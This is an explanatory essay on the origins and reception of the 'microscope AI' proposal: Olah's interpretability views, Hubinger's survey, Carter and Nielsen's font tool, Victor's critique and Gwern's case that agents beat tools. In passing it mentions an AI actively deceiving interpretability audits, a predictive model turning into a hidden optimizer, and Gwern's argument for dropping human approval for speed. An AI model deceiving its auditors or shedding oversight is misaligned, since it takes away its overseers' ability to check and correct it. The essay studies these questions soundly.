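# Microscope AI: where the idea came from and how it was received in 2019 and 2020

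## What was proposed in November 2019, and by whom

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of powerful machine learning without building machines that act. People would train a strong model on a large body of data, look inside it to work out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model itself would not trade shares or run a laboratory, and nobody would depend on its answers. AI safety researchers know the idea mostly from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post that Evan Hubinger published under the name evhub on 1 November 2019. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.) The post sets out the views of Olah, who at the time led Clarity, the OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks.

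### What the proposal takes for granted

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It can take the pixels of a photograph as input and produce a label such as "dog". A training program compares the network's labels with the correct ones over a very large number of photographs, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce mistakes. The network learns to recognise a dog this way, without anyone writing down rules. The trained weights contain whatever it takes to tell a dog from a cat, but no one can simply read it off. Interpretability, also called transparency in the texts of 2019, is the attempt to work out what the weights contain.

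A predictive model learns to fill in data that already exist. To train a language model, engineers give it a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word, and compare these probabilities with the actual next word. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text, which stays the same whatever the model predicts. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a model of this kind, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, took its success as a sign that developers could afford to train powerful predictors.

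In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts on an environment, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. One of Hubinger's examples is OpenAI's game of hide and seek, in which simulated players learned to hide from and hunt one another. The system's behaviour determines which data it learns from next. Collecting data this way is slow, and the system needs a lot of it, so Hubinger expected full-scale reinforcement learning to cost much more than language modelling. The two also differ in a way that matters for safety, because reinforcement learning directly rewards getting results in an environment and the training of a predictive model does not. One later dispute was about whether a predictive model could become a goal-seeking system anyway.

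The proposal also assumes that people can find understandable concepts inside a network, and by 2019 there was some evidence that they could. Feature visualization, a technique that Olah helped to develop, searches for the image that makes a chosen unit in a network respond as strongly as possible. If the search keeps producing floppy ears, the unit probably has something to do with dogs. The Clarity team had also studied circuits, small groups of connected units that do a job together. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes one that the team found in an image network, which recognises dogs facing either way by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results. The same circuit appeared in many different networks. Olah had also noticed that stronger networks tended to have clearer concepts inside them. For example, InceptionV1 was easier to interpret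 than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier.

In a comment under the post, he remarked that image models had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart, a small example of learning about the world this way. But all of these examples come from image classifiers, which are a narrow base for a plan about advanced AI.

Olah wanted to challenge the last assumption. Safety researchers mostly pictured advanced AI as an agent, a system that chooses and takes actions in the world in pursuit of a goal, partly for theoretical reasons. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, researchers in the period when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were the prominent figures followed a wider trend in AI research. They modelled an AI system as a rational agent that maximises expected value, which means that it weighs the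 value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. They identified many dangers by imagining such an agent at work in the real world.

The other part was the practical argument that agents looked more useful than systems that only give advice, so a developer who refused to build them would presumably lose to one who did. Olah mostly agreed, and cited Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. But it bothered him that a community so concerned about races to the bottom had apparently just accepted that someone must build agents. As Hubinger puts it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, "there’s no universal law compelling us to do so". He names Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which imagines general intelligence as a collection of AI services, as a notable exception to the consensus.

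### The proposal step by step

The post describes the procedure in a single sentence, which can be divided into four steps. Someone trains a predictive model on a body of data, inspects it with interpretability tools, works out from this what the model has learned, and uses that insight to inform whatever they want to do.

Suppose medical researchers want to understand a disease, and they train a model that accurately predicts how patients will fare based on their records. To use the model as a microscope, the researchers look for the internal features on which its predictions depend, rather than using it to forecast outcomes for new patients. They find that one feature tracks a combination of early signs that no doctor had thought to put together. This gives them a hypothesis about the disease that they can state in words and test in a trial, even if they delete the model.

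Hubinger described the idea slightly differently in his survey of May 2020. In that version, people train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use transparency tools during training to verify that it "isn't performing any optimization", meaning that it has not itself become a system that searches for ways to reach some goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned, so as to guide human decisions. The 2019 post doesn't make this check during training part of the procedure. It also allows people to act on the insights "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way", whereas the survey mentions only human decision-making. Arguments about whether microscope AI is safe therefore need to specify the version, because the earlier one allows a machine to act on the insights.

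### Google Translate and the knowledge inside it

Olah likes to explain the idea with Google Translate. A user types in a French sentence and gets an English one back, but knows no more French than before. Yet the network could hardly translate well without having learned a good deal about both languages, such as which sense of a word goes with which neighbouring words, or how word order changes between them. Some of this knowledge may not be in any grammar book, and all of it is stored in the weights, where the user never sees it.

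An interface could give direct access to that knowledge. A linguist could use it to browse what the network has registered about French and English, compare it with existing theories, and perhaps learn something new about how the two languages relate. She might never use it to translate a sentence. In Olah's analogy, Google Translate in its existing form is the oracle or tool, and the interface is the microscope. The post describes the interface as a possibility and doesn't claim that anyone had built one.

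The example distinguishes the microscope from three other kinds of system that often come up in this debate by where their usefulness comes from.

| Kind of system | What it does | Where its usefulness comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal | Its actions | A robot that cleans the floor |
| Tool | Produces information or suggestions and leaves the acting to people | Its outputs, once a person acts on them | Google Translate |
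| Oracle | Answers questions | Its answers | A system that doctors ask about the cause of a disease |
| Microscope | Holds what it learned in training, for people to inspect | What people learn from its internals | An interface to the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate |

The post does not distinguish tools from oracles, and usage also varied elsewhere. Steven Byrnes, commenting on evhub's post, used "oracle" for any system that helps people answer questions, which made microscopes a kind of oracle. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that a microscope differs from other models only in how people use it after training. This seems right, and it means that a trained network remains a microscope only as long as its owners don't use it as an oracle.

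### Four uses for interpretability

Hubinger lists four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. The list follows Olah's order of importance, and microscope AI is last.

Auditing, at the top, means examining a system's insides before deploying it to see whether it learned the right thing, and throwing it away and starting again if it didn't. Olah calls this a mulligan, after the free second shot golfers allow one another in friendly games. His team was measuring its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to diagnose the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. The hope was that tools good enough to win this game reliably would also catch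 real faults. Hubinger adds that the mulligan helps as long as the AI isn't actively deceiving the tools.

The next idea is deliberate design. Machine learning researchers in 2019 mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best on standard tests. If they understood why their models worked, they could design them deliberately and predict how they would fail. Olah compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they find the lack of an analysis alarming. He accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up AI progress, but was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the harm.

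The third use is feedback on process. Trainers could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, that this sort of training might produce a model that merely looks right in the interface. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic comparison of the high-level concepts of two models, which would let an overseer follow how a model changes during training.

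All three of these uses are meant to make a deployed model less dangerous, whereas microscope AI avoids deploying the model at all. Olah had the least confidence in microscope AI because he thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he was mostly betting on the other three uses. So critics who attack microscope AI as a complete plan for safe AI are attacking an idea that its best-known advocate put last of the four. The uses overlap somewhat. Olah wanted a large part of the machine learning field to catalogue what networks contain, and Hubinger notes that this would in effect already be microscope use.

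### Whose idea it was

The post opens with "Note: I am not Chris Olah." Hubinger had discussed the material with Olah at length, but he warns that everything in the post is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and in places he adds his own opinions. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". This endorses the post in general, but its sentences are still Hubinger's. A later reviewer, who goes by orthonormal, valued the content but found the genre "a weird intellectual ghostwriting", and could see no way around that.

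Olah also wrote that if the views seemed new to safety researchers, the credit belonged more to a separate community than to him. That community was loosely gathered around *Distill*, an online journal he had helped to found. Careers in machine learning depended largely on conference papers with record scores, and *Distill* gave researchers a recognised place to publish explanations, visualizations and interactive diagrams instead. He said the microscope idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had written in *Distill* about using AI to extend human thought. Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI". Olah added that not everyone in this circle would share his views on safety and that he spoke only for himself.

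Olah and Hubinger both later worked at the AI company Anthropic. Olah was there by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him for the podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Hubinger adapted a later post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from a document he had written for colleagues there, and he thanks Olah in the post.

### The reception, 2019 to 2021

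Discussion started in the comments under the post, on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, and on its sister site LessWrong. Olah answered questions there, as did Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team. Other commenters included Wei Dai, Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes. Ben Pace curated the post, which moved it to the top of the front page and emailed it to subscribers. On 6 November 2019, five days after publication, the post appeared in issue 72 of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a weekly digest of AI alignment research.

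Hubinger returned to the subject on 29 May 2020 with the forum version of his survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, in which microscope AI is the fifth proposal. He later turned the survey into a paper. Issue 102 of Shah's newsletter featured it as "a list of full proposals for AI alignment". Hubinger also assessed microscope AI and two other proposals in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*.

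Around the end of 2020, LessWrong held a review in which users nominated, assessed and voted on posts from 2019. Daniel Filan nominated and reviewed Hubinger's post on Olah's views. The site announced the results in its *2019 Review* on 1 February 2021. In all, 88 people had voted on 116 posts. Hubinger's post was not among the top fifteen in the vote of the site's established users, but its page on the Alignment Forum carries the label "Best of LessWrong 2019".

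## The case for using models as instruments of understanding

Olah argued for something like microscope AI nearly five years before Hubinger's post, though his argument then had nothing to do with safety. In January 2015 he published the essay *Visualizing Representations* on his blog, based mostly on his work as an intern in Google's deep learning group. He wanted to know what goes on inside neural networks, and came to think that people could also learn about the data by finding out.

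### Looking through a network at its data

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and Olah calls each version of the data a representation. In one of his examples, a network has to tell apart two curves on a plane that no straight line can separate. The hidden layers, those between input and output, bend and stretch the plane until a straight line can separate the curves. When a layer has only two or three neurons, anyone can plot the result and see how the layer changed the data. Real networks have far too many neurons for that, so Olah used t-SNE, a technique that flattens such data into a picture while trying to keep each point close to its neighbours.

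Olah's favourite result was a map of Wikipedia. Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado at Google had trained a network to predict which words occur in a piece of text. The network assigned each article a list of numbers, and similar articles got similar lists. Olah took the lists for a random sample of English articles and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions. Sport, music, films, species and science each took up a large region, with smaller patches inside for topics as narrow as tennis. The size of the sport region surprised him. He thought it was so large because individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles.

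The map of Wikipedia came entirely from the network's internals, which makes it a small case of microscope use. Nobody involved cared about the network's predictions, since anyone could read the articles. Olah wrote that he wasn't even sure the map was terribly useful. Counting articles could also have shown how much of Wikipedia is about sport.

Olah compared pictures like this to the view through a telescope. An observer learns something about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". Researchers already drew pictures of data to understand their networks. Olah proposed using networks to draw pictures of data that people want to understand, and thought hardly anyone had explored this.

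The comparison rests on a stronger claim, that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". The reasoning seems to be that a network can only recognise objects in photographs if it has captured whatever makes them recognisable, so a full explanation of the network would also have to explain what makes them recognisable. Olah supports the claim in a footnote with an argument about support vector machines, an older and simpler method that people sometimes recommend because they can understand it. He says that people understand support vector machines but not visual pattern recognition. If support vector machines could solve visual pattern recognition, people would understand it. He concludes that support vector machines can't solve it, and neither can any other model that people really understand. He said he was "pretty serious" about this argument, though he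 didn't offer it as a proof.

The argument supports microscope AI but also raises a difficulty for it. If understanding a model brings understanding of its data, then a model of something people find baffling will also be baffling until they begin to understand the subject. A user can't get an explanation of a disease from the model without doing the work of understanding the disease. That work is easier with the network than with the raw data, because the network's representations tend to be simpler. Olah said they were "much nicer than the original data", though nobody had optimised them for human brains and he had no idea how anyone would.

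This is also why he didn't apply t-SNE directly to the raw text. Flattening raw data usually discards nearly everything of interest, which he compares to keeping only the average colour of a photograph. The network first rearranges the data so that distance is related to meaning.

Word vectors show this better than the map does. A network that works on language gives each word a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gives a direction that corresponds to gender. Olah took vectors that a Stanford group had computed from text including Wikipedia and looked for the words furthest along this direction at each end. At the masculine end he found words to do with the military, leadership and sport, and at the feminine end words to do with reproduction, romance, healthcare and entertainment. English speakers are already partly aware of these associations, but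 the vectors made them measurable. Olah hoped that sociologists might use the method. He also warned that the results depend on the text, and that vectors from nineteenth-century novels would presumably be different. The vectors therefore show how words are used in a particular body of writing, which is a narrower fact about the world than a careless user might assume.

A further difficulty is that someone looking into a neural network often can't tell whether they have found something about the network or about the subject it was trained on. In the telescope comparison, Olah remarks that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, but astronomers know how a telescope works and can usually tell a scratch from a star. Olah also examined a network that translated English into French, and found that its representation of a whole sentence depended mostly on the first word. He suggested that this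 might be because the network was about to produce the first word of the translation, or because the first word is the hardest to translate. The picture looked just like the others, yet it probably revealed more about this translation system than about English. Anyone using a network as a microscope needs some way to check which kind of finding they have.

Olah ends the essay with a larger worry about data that people don't understand. Machine learning had mostly taught computers to handle data that people already understand, such as images and speech, but he expected it to move on to data that they don't. People could then use computers as a bridge to that data, or "surrender entire modalities" to the computers. He thought it might depend on the user interface whether AI became a black box or "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind".

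### A tool for making letters bolder

In his acknowledgements, Olah credits Michael Nielsen with helping to persuade him that interactive pictures were worth taking seriously. On 4 December 2017, nearly three years later, Nielsen and Shan Carter published their own version of the argument in *Distill*, titled *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. It starts from the question of what computers are for. The builders of ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, wanted it to calculate artillery tables for the US Army. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed that people could instead work with computers in real time to extend their own ability to solve problems. Carter and Nielsen trace his influence through Alan Kay at the research centre Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple to many of the central ideas of modern computing.

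This tradition is called intelligence augmentation, and it has usually been separate from artificial intelligence, which aims to make machines do intellectual tasks on their own. Carter and Nielsen wanted to combine the two by using AI systems to find new methods of augmentation. Their main tool is the generative interface, a set of controls that lets a person explore what a generative model has learned. A generative model is a network that produces new examples of some kind of thing, such as faces, sentences or, in their demonstration, fonts.

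An image of a single character, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The font model, which James Wexler trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web, needs only 40, called latent variables. The network turns these 40 values into the 4,096 pixels of a letter, and changing them changes the font. To compress so many fonts into so few numbers, the network has to capture what fonts have in common, so it can also produce plausible fonts that it wasn't trained on.

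Now suppose a designer wants a bolder version of her font. The tool finds the direction of boldness in the following way:

1. Someone picks a set of bold fonts and a set of fonts that aren't bold.
2. The tool looks up the 40 latent values of each font and averages them within each set.
3. It subtracts the non-bold average from the bold average. The result is the bolding vector, b.
4. It takes the latent values z of the designer's own font and computes z + a·b, where the number a sets how bold the letter should be.
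5. The network turns the new values into pixels.

Suppose a model has two latent variables instead of 40. If the bold fonts average (5, 2) and the others average (3, 2), the bolding vector is (2, 0). A font at (1, 4) moves to (2, 4) when a is one half, and to (3, 4) when a is one. (Wexler's model uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition because its latent vectors must keep a fixed length.) The same method works for italics and letter width. Users can also make their own control by dragging five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and five to ten without into another.

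As the designer moves along the bolding vector, the font tool lowers the bar of a capital A and thickens the inner edges of the strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the small triangle at the top open, which makes the letter easier to read. A crude program that thickened every stroke would soon fill the triangle with ink. The tool also keeps the height of the letters roughly constant. Professional type designers do both, but nobody wrote these rules into the tool. The network learned them from its examples, and a user can learn them by watching the A change.

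Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the tool works badly in places. Many of its fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and strong bolding roughens the edges and erodes the serifs. They also see no good reason why one fixed vector should suit every font, since designers embolden serif and sans-serif type quite differently. A more worrying problem occurs in models of faces, where adding a "smile vector" can make a face look more feminine because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. The method finds whatever differs between the two sets of examples, including differences unrelated to the one the user had in mind.

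### Outsourcing thought and changing it

Carter and Nielsen use the font tool to make a larger point about computers, which people usually picture as machines that solve problems for them. A Go player who asks a computer for the best move gets it, but becomes no better at the game. Carter and Nielsen call this cognitive outsourcing, and note that people who imagine future AI as an oracle are imagining more of this outsourcing.

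The alternative is for the computer to give people new tools for thinking. People invented words, maps and algebra, and those who grow up with them use them without noticing. In 1637 Descartes showed how to express geometry in algebra, which let mathematicians have thoughts they could not have had before. Photoshop did something similar, on a smaller scale, for people who edit pictures. After using the font tool for a while, a designer might likewise start to think in terms of its operations even when away from the computer.

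New ways of thinking can look strange at first. Richard Feynman mystified his audience when he presented his diagrams for the interaction of light and matter at a workshop in 1948, while Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra was an immediate success. The two approaches were mathematically equivalent, but physicists eventually found Feynman's more powerful. If that is typical, the first good interface to a strong model may well look like nonsense to the experts it is meant to help. This is some reason to be patient with microscope AI, although the same argument could be used to defend a useless interface.

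In the terms of the 2019 debate, the font tool is partly a microscope and partly an ordinary tool. It gives people access to a model's internals, but its output is still a font, which is what most users will want. Carter and Nielsen admit that the rule about enclosed space is "merely implicit in the model", and would have preferred a system that identified the important principles it had learned and displayed them openly. They were also able to recognise the rule because type designers already followed it. A principle that no person knows would be harder to recognise. Carter and Nielsen imagine training a model on paintings from before Cubism and finding Cubism in it, which they say was beyond the models of 2017.

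They also propose judging their programme by whether scientists in other fields use such tools "to develop understanding in ways not otherwise possible", a test that applies equally to Microscope AI.

### Bret Victor's reply

Carter and Nielsen sent a draft to Bret Victor, an interface designer who had worked at Apple. Olah's 2015 essay had already quoted a talk in which Victor describes microscopes and telescopes as tools that adapt the world to human senses, and suggests that other tools could make unthinkable thoughts thinkable. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) warned that his notes on the draft might sound oppositional "because, well, I'm opposed", and he disliked nearly everything about it.

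Carter and Nielsen wrote that the font tool makes the rule about enclosed space available to the user. Victor asked whether it makes available the bolded font or knowledge of the rule. In his view, a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves that person understanding more. He added that the font tool just generates ugly fonts for people who don't know any better, whereas a good book or class would teach them to see what skilled designers see.

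This seems right about the font tool, at least for a user who only wants bold letters. It doesn't count against microscope AI, which by definition is useful only through what people learn, but it is a good test of whether something counts as microscope AI. The 2019 post also allows insights from the model to guide actions in some automated way, and that version fails the test. If a program extracts a pattern from one network and passes it straight to another machine, nobody has learned anything, so Victor's question would apply again.

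Victor borrowed another objection from Alan Kay, who compared bad software to a prosthesis on a healthy limb, which makes the limb wither. Kay preferred the bicycle to the car because a bicycle amplifies the rider's effort instead of replacing it. Victor also cited Sherry Turkle's book *Simulation and Its Discontents*, which describes students and professionals who worked faster with computational tools but understood less, and who made mistakes that someone who had learned to think about the subject wouldn't make. A microscope is closer to the bicycle than an oracle is, since its user still has to work out what the features mean. But the more of that work the interface does, the more it resembles the car. An interface that presented finished principles in plain English would be very convenient, but its users would have little more reason to trust those principles than an oracle's users have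 to trust its answers.

Carter and Nielsen had also compared generative models to scientific theories, because both replace many details with a few variables. Thermodynamics, for instance, describes a system of about 10²³ molecules with a handful of quantities such as temperature and pressure. Victor replied that scientists care most about the facts that don't fit a theory. He mentioned the Lamb shift, a small discrepancy in the energy levels of hydrogen that the theory of the time couldn't explain. One wrong prediction refutes a theory and shows physicists where to look next, whereas the users of machine learning models mostly accept errors and carry on.

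That objection does apply to microscope AI. A network can predict well on average and still misrepresent the cases that matter, as the smile vector shows. Whatever people read out of a model is therefore at best a hypothesis, which they have to test against the world in the usual way. Nothing in the proposal prevents this. A medical researcher who finds an unexpected feature in a model of patient records can run a trial and also study the patients for whom the model fails. But this makes the microscope a source of hypotheses, which is more modest than a store of ready-made knowledge.

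Some of the other complaints apply mainly to art. Victor recalled that when he used the typeface Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him the company was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. A model trained only on pixels can't learn the associations a typeface carries. Victor also thought that invention means going beyond what people consider natural, while these interfaces keep their users within it. Both problems matter less for a biologist looking for regularities in protein data. They may matter as much to a historian or a sociologist as to a type designer, because the meaning of historical and social data also lies partly outside the data.

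Victor's last and most serious objection was to Carter and Nielsen's hope that models would discover deep principles, recognise them as important, and show them to people. To him this seemed like a lot of outsourcing, given that Carter and Nielsen had criticised outsourcing themselves. People choose their questions for human reasons, such as medical need, beauty or personal curiosity, and he doubted that a machine would come up with the same principles. He also asked what happens when people "lose the ability to discover deep principles for themselves" and depend on tools to find meaning in the world.

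The worry about the choice of principles is easier to answer. A predictive model learns whatever helps it predict the data, but people choose the data and which of the model's learned features to examine. Their interests still guide the search, though less directly than in ordinary research. The worry about dependence is harder to answer. If microscope AI worked as its supporters hope, much of science might consist of reading what models had already learned, and scientists could get worse at discovering things unaided. Oracles and agents would leave even less to people, which is a good argument for microscopes if you expect strong AI to arrive anyway. But it won't satisfy someone who, like Victor, is asking whether this is a good way to live, and I doubt any argument about safety would.

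The published essay thanks Victor for his feedback. It also keeps most of the passages he had attacked, including the one about Cubism.

### What Olah added by 2019

The essays of 2015 and 2017 make their case without relying on the dangers of agents. Carter and Nielsen thought that new ways of thinking would be worth having even if machines surpassed people at every intellectual task. By the time Hubinger interviewed him at length, Olah also wanted microscopes because they might let people do without agents. In reply to a question under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he wrote that agents trained by reinforcement learning have "a much wider range of accident concerns" than models trained in other ways.

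This strengthened Olah's complaint that safety researchers warned about races to the bottom, in which developers cut corners because they expect their rivals to, yet accepted that somebody would build agents. A safety researcher could fairly reply that predicting a race isn't the same as approving of it, and that preparing for agents makes sense if they are coming. But if everybody prepares only for agents, nobody finds out whether there was an alternative, and his complaint seems strongest on that point.

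An alternative would need far better interpretability tools, or a different kind of machine learning field, and Olah hoped for both. He imagined researchers studying trained networks much as biologists study organisms. Many would record which circuits appear in which models and never build a new model. Others would use these findings to improve designs deliberately. Olah gave the example of the image network InceptionV1, where the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. Someone who wanted the network to handle curvature better might try adding neurons there. He conceded that his team had spent a lot of time reaching such suggestions, while somebody else added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

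Rohin Shah defended the general outlook in the same comment thread. He argued that in most of science and engineering, people build useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, while things assembled at random either fail or have unintended side effects. He thought machine learning only looks like an exception because outsiders don't see the random assemblies that failed. On this view, better understanding of AI is good for ordinary reasons, and explaining how it could be dangerous takes a more complicated argument. Raymond Arnold, who comments as Raemon, was less sure. He put moderate probability on there being a stage at which people understand enough to build something powerful but not enough to make it safe.

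Olah saw several reasons why researchers might want to join such a field. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he expected interpretability to suit people without access to the enormous computers that a few laboratories used to train the largest models. There were plenty of easy discoveries left to make, and the work appealed to a traditional scientific wish to understand things. Olah shared that wish, and admitted in the comments that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism did, and that he found the partial answers "tantalizingly beautiful". He thought this was normal for a young line of research, and cited Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. But when he interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups, almost all of them said they would care about interpretability if it told them how to improve their models.

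The obvious obstacle to this kind of work was that researchers' careers depended on record scores, and Olah tried to address this with the journal *Distill*. According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he started it partly to reduce "research debt" by explaining existing results unusually clearly. Hubinger describes it as an "adapter" between two ways of judging research, with enough features of an academic journal for other researchers to take its articles seriously and cite them. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, called *Distill* an interesting step but thought this kind of work still took too much effort for the reward, compared with what else an enterprising researcher could do.

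The field could also recruit neuroscientists, who trace connections and circuits in animal brains, and systems biologists, who study how proteins interact. Olah thought their standards of evidence and their eye for recurring patterns might be as valuable here as expertise in machine learning. He told them they could get funding, would find experiments much easier to run, and would have many publishable results to find. He is surely right about the experiments, because a researcher can switch off any neuron in an artificial network, measure all the others, and repeat this as often as she likes, which no one can do with a mouse's brain.

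In March 2020, *Zoom In*, a *Distill* article by Olah and his colleagues, made the comparison with natural science explicit. Interpretability had no agreed way to judge its results, and *Zoom In* noted that researchers tended to borrow standards from neighbouring fields. Those from deep learning wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted to evaluate methods as their own field did. Olah and his colleagues instead aimed, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary, to treat interpretability as a natural science like biology or chemistry. In such a science, a careful description of one circuit can be a result in its own right.

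A contributor who signed himself Matthew gave an early, less hopeful outside opinion of the 2019 proposal in Shah's Alignment Newsletter. He also wrote the summary, and Shah added no opinion of his own on this item. Matthew's best guess for how to avoid deception and catastrophic planning in AI systems was to use transparency tools. He was most excited about auditing models and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers. He was "more pessimistic" about microscope AI because it would require new incentives for machine learning as a whole, "which is quite difficult". He said he might think differently if people could somehow coordinate the development of the technology.

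His reason has little to do with whether microscopes would work. It would apply about equally to deliberate design, which also depends on a field that rewards understanding. A single laboratory with good tools could presumably study its own models without waiting for the rest of the field to change, but it couldn't by itself stop its competitors from building agents.

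## The objection that agents would win

A laboratory that used its models only as microscopes would have to compete with laboratories whose systems acted for themselves. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued that systems without the power to act would lose in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essay that Olah cited and mostly agreed with. Gwern was writing about tools, but if tools lose to agents, microscopes presumably do too, because they offer their users even less than tools do and make no suggestions at all.

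Gwern traces the idea of tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wrote about it in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Such a program first calculates which action would do best on some measure, and then either shows the result to a person, as a tool does, or carries out the action, as an agent does. Programmers can usually keep these two steps apart, so Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent system could remain a tool, and he expected it to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Gwern doubted that people would settle for tools, partly because acting is worth more than advising and partly because he thought that systems that can act also learn better.

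### The price of waiting for people

The economic half of the argument is that people want results, and advice is a substitute for them. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather be at her destination without driving, and an investor who pays for advice about shares would rather have the money. Once a system can do the whole job, customers have a reason to prefer it to one that tells them how.

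Waiting for a person also takes time. Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. He analyses it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If people take up a share h of the time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. However large s gets, the speedup stays below 1/h. If a human overseer takes up half the time, for example, trading can never become more than twice as fast.

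Waiting for a person's approval slows decisions by a larger factor as programs improve. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person who approves it. Removing the person makes it twice as fast. If a better program needs only half a second, the decision takes 5.5 seconds with the person, and removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. A firm may well accept a program that is worse in other respects to gain that much speed.

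YouTube made this kind of change to its recommendations. Its old system predicted what a user would watch next. The new one was trained by reinforcement learning, which takes into account how each recommendation affects what the user does later. According to a May 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The work left for humans was preparing openings. A player who had learned a lot about chess by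 studying the program's internals would presumably still have lost to the program.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. The strength of that pressure must depend on the work. In trading, a microscope is useless because the person would take up nearly all of the time. But if a medical trial takes five years, a month spent studying a model beforehand adds less than two per cent to the total. Amdahl's law then favours the microscope, since the trial is the slow part and removing the researcher would save very little time.

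### Learning by acting

The other half of the argument is about intelligence. Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than most safety researchers do, and counts almost any choice an algorithm makes as an action. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on, or how to design another network. In the most extreme case, a system can run experiments in the world and learn from the results.

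Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a milligram, and knows that it lies between zero and one gram. If the laboratory tests doses at random, it will need about a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the range still in doubt, each result halves that range, and ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε with random doses, where ε is the error the laboratory will accept, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) when it chooses each dose based on earlier results. Gwern cites a result of this form from the literature on active learning, the study of algorithms that choose their own data.

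AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is his best example of learning by acting. Its developers first trained a network to predict the next move in records of human games. They then had the program play against itself, which took it from the level of a professional to well beyond any human. In those games it could explore positions that never occurred in the records. Networks trained only on human games have unexpected weaknesses. For instance, they can respond badly to an opponent who mirrors their moves, because the strategy is so poor that hardly anyone in the records tried it.

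Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, which makes it a tool, so it matches a tool where acting is useless and does better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a developer with a fixed budget gets neither. Gwern concedes that his methods are harder to implement and can need much more computation. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but recommends it for learning to control complex things.

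The half of the objection about learning is a more serious problem for microscopes than the economic half. Supporters can answer the economic half by giving up fast, routine decisions and concentrating on slow, important ones. But a microscope's usefulness is limited by what the model knows. If models that act end up knowing more, people who study only predictive models are studying the second-best source. They will also find gaps in the model's knowledge hard to notice, because the model was never in a situation that would have exposed them.

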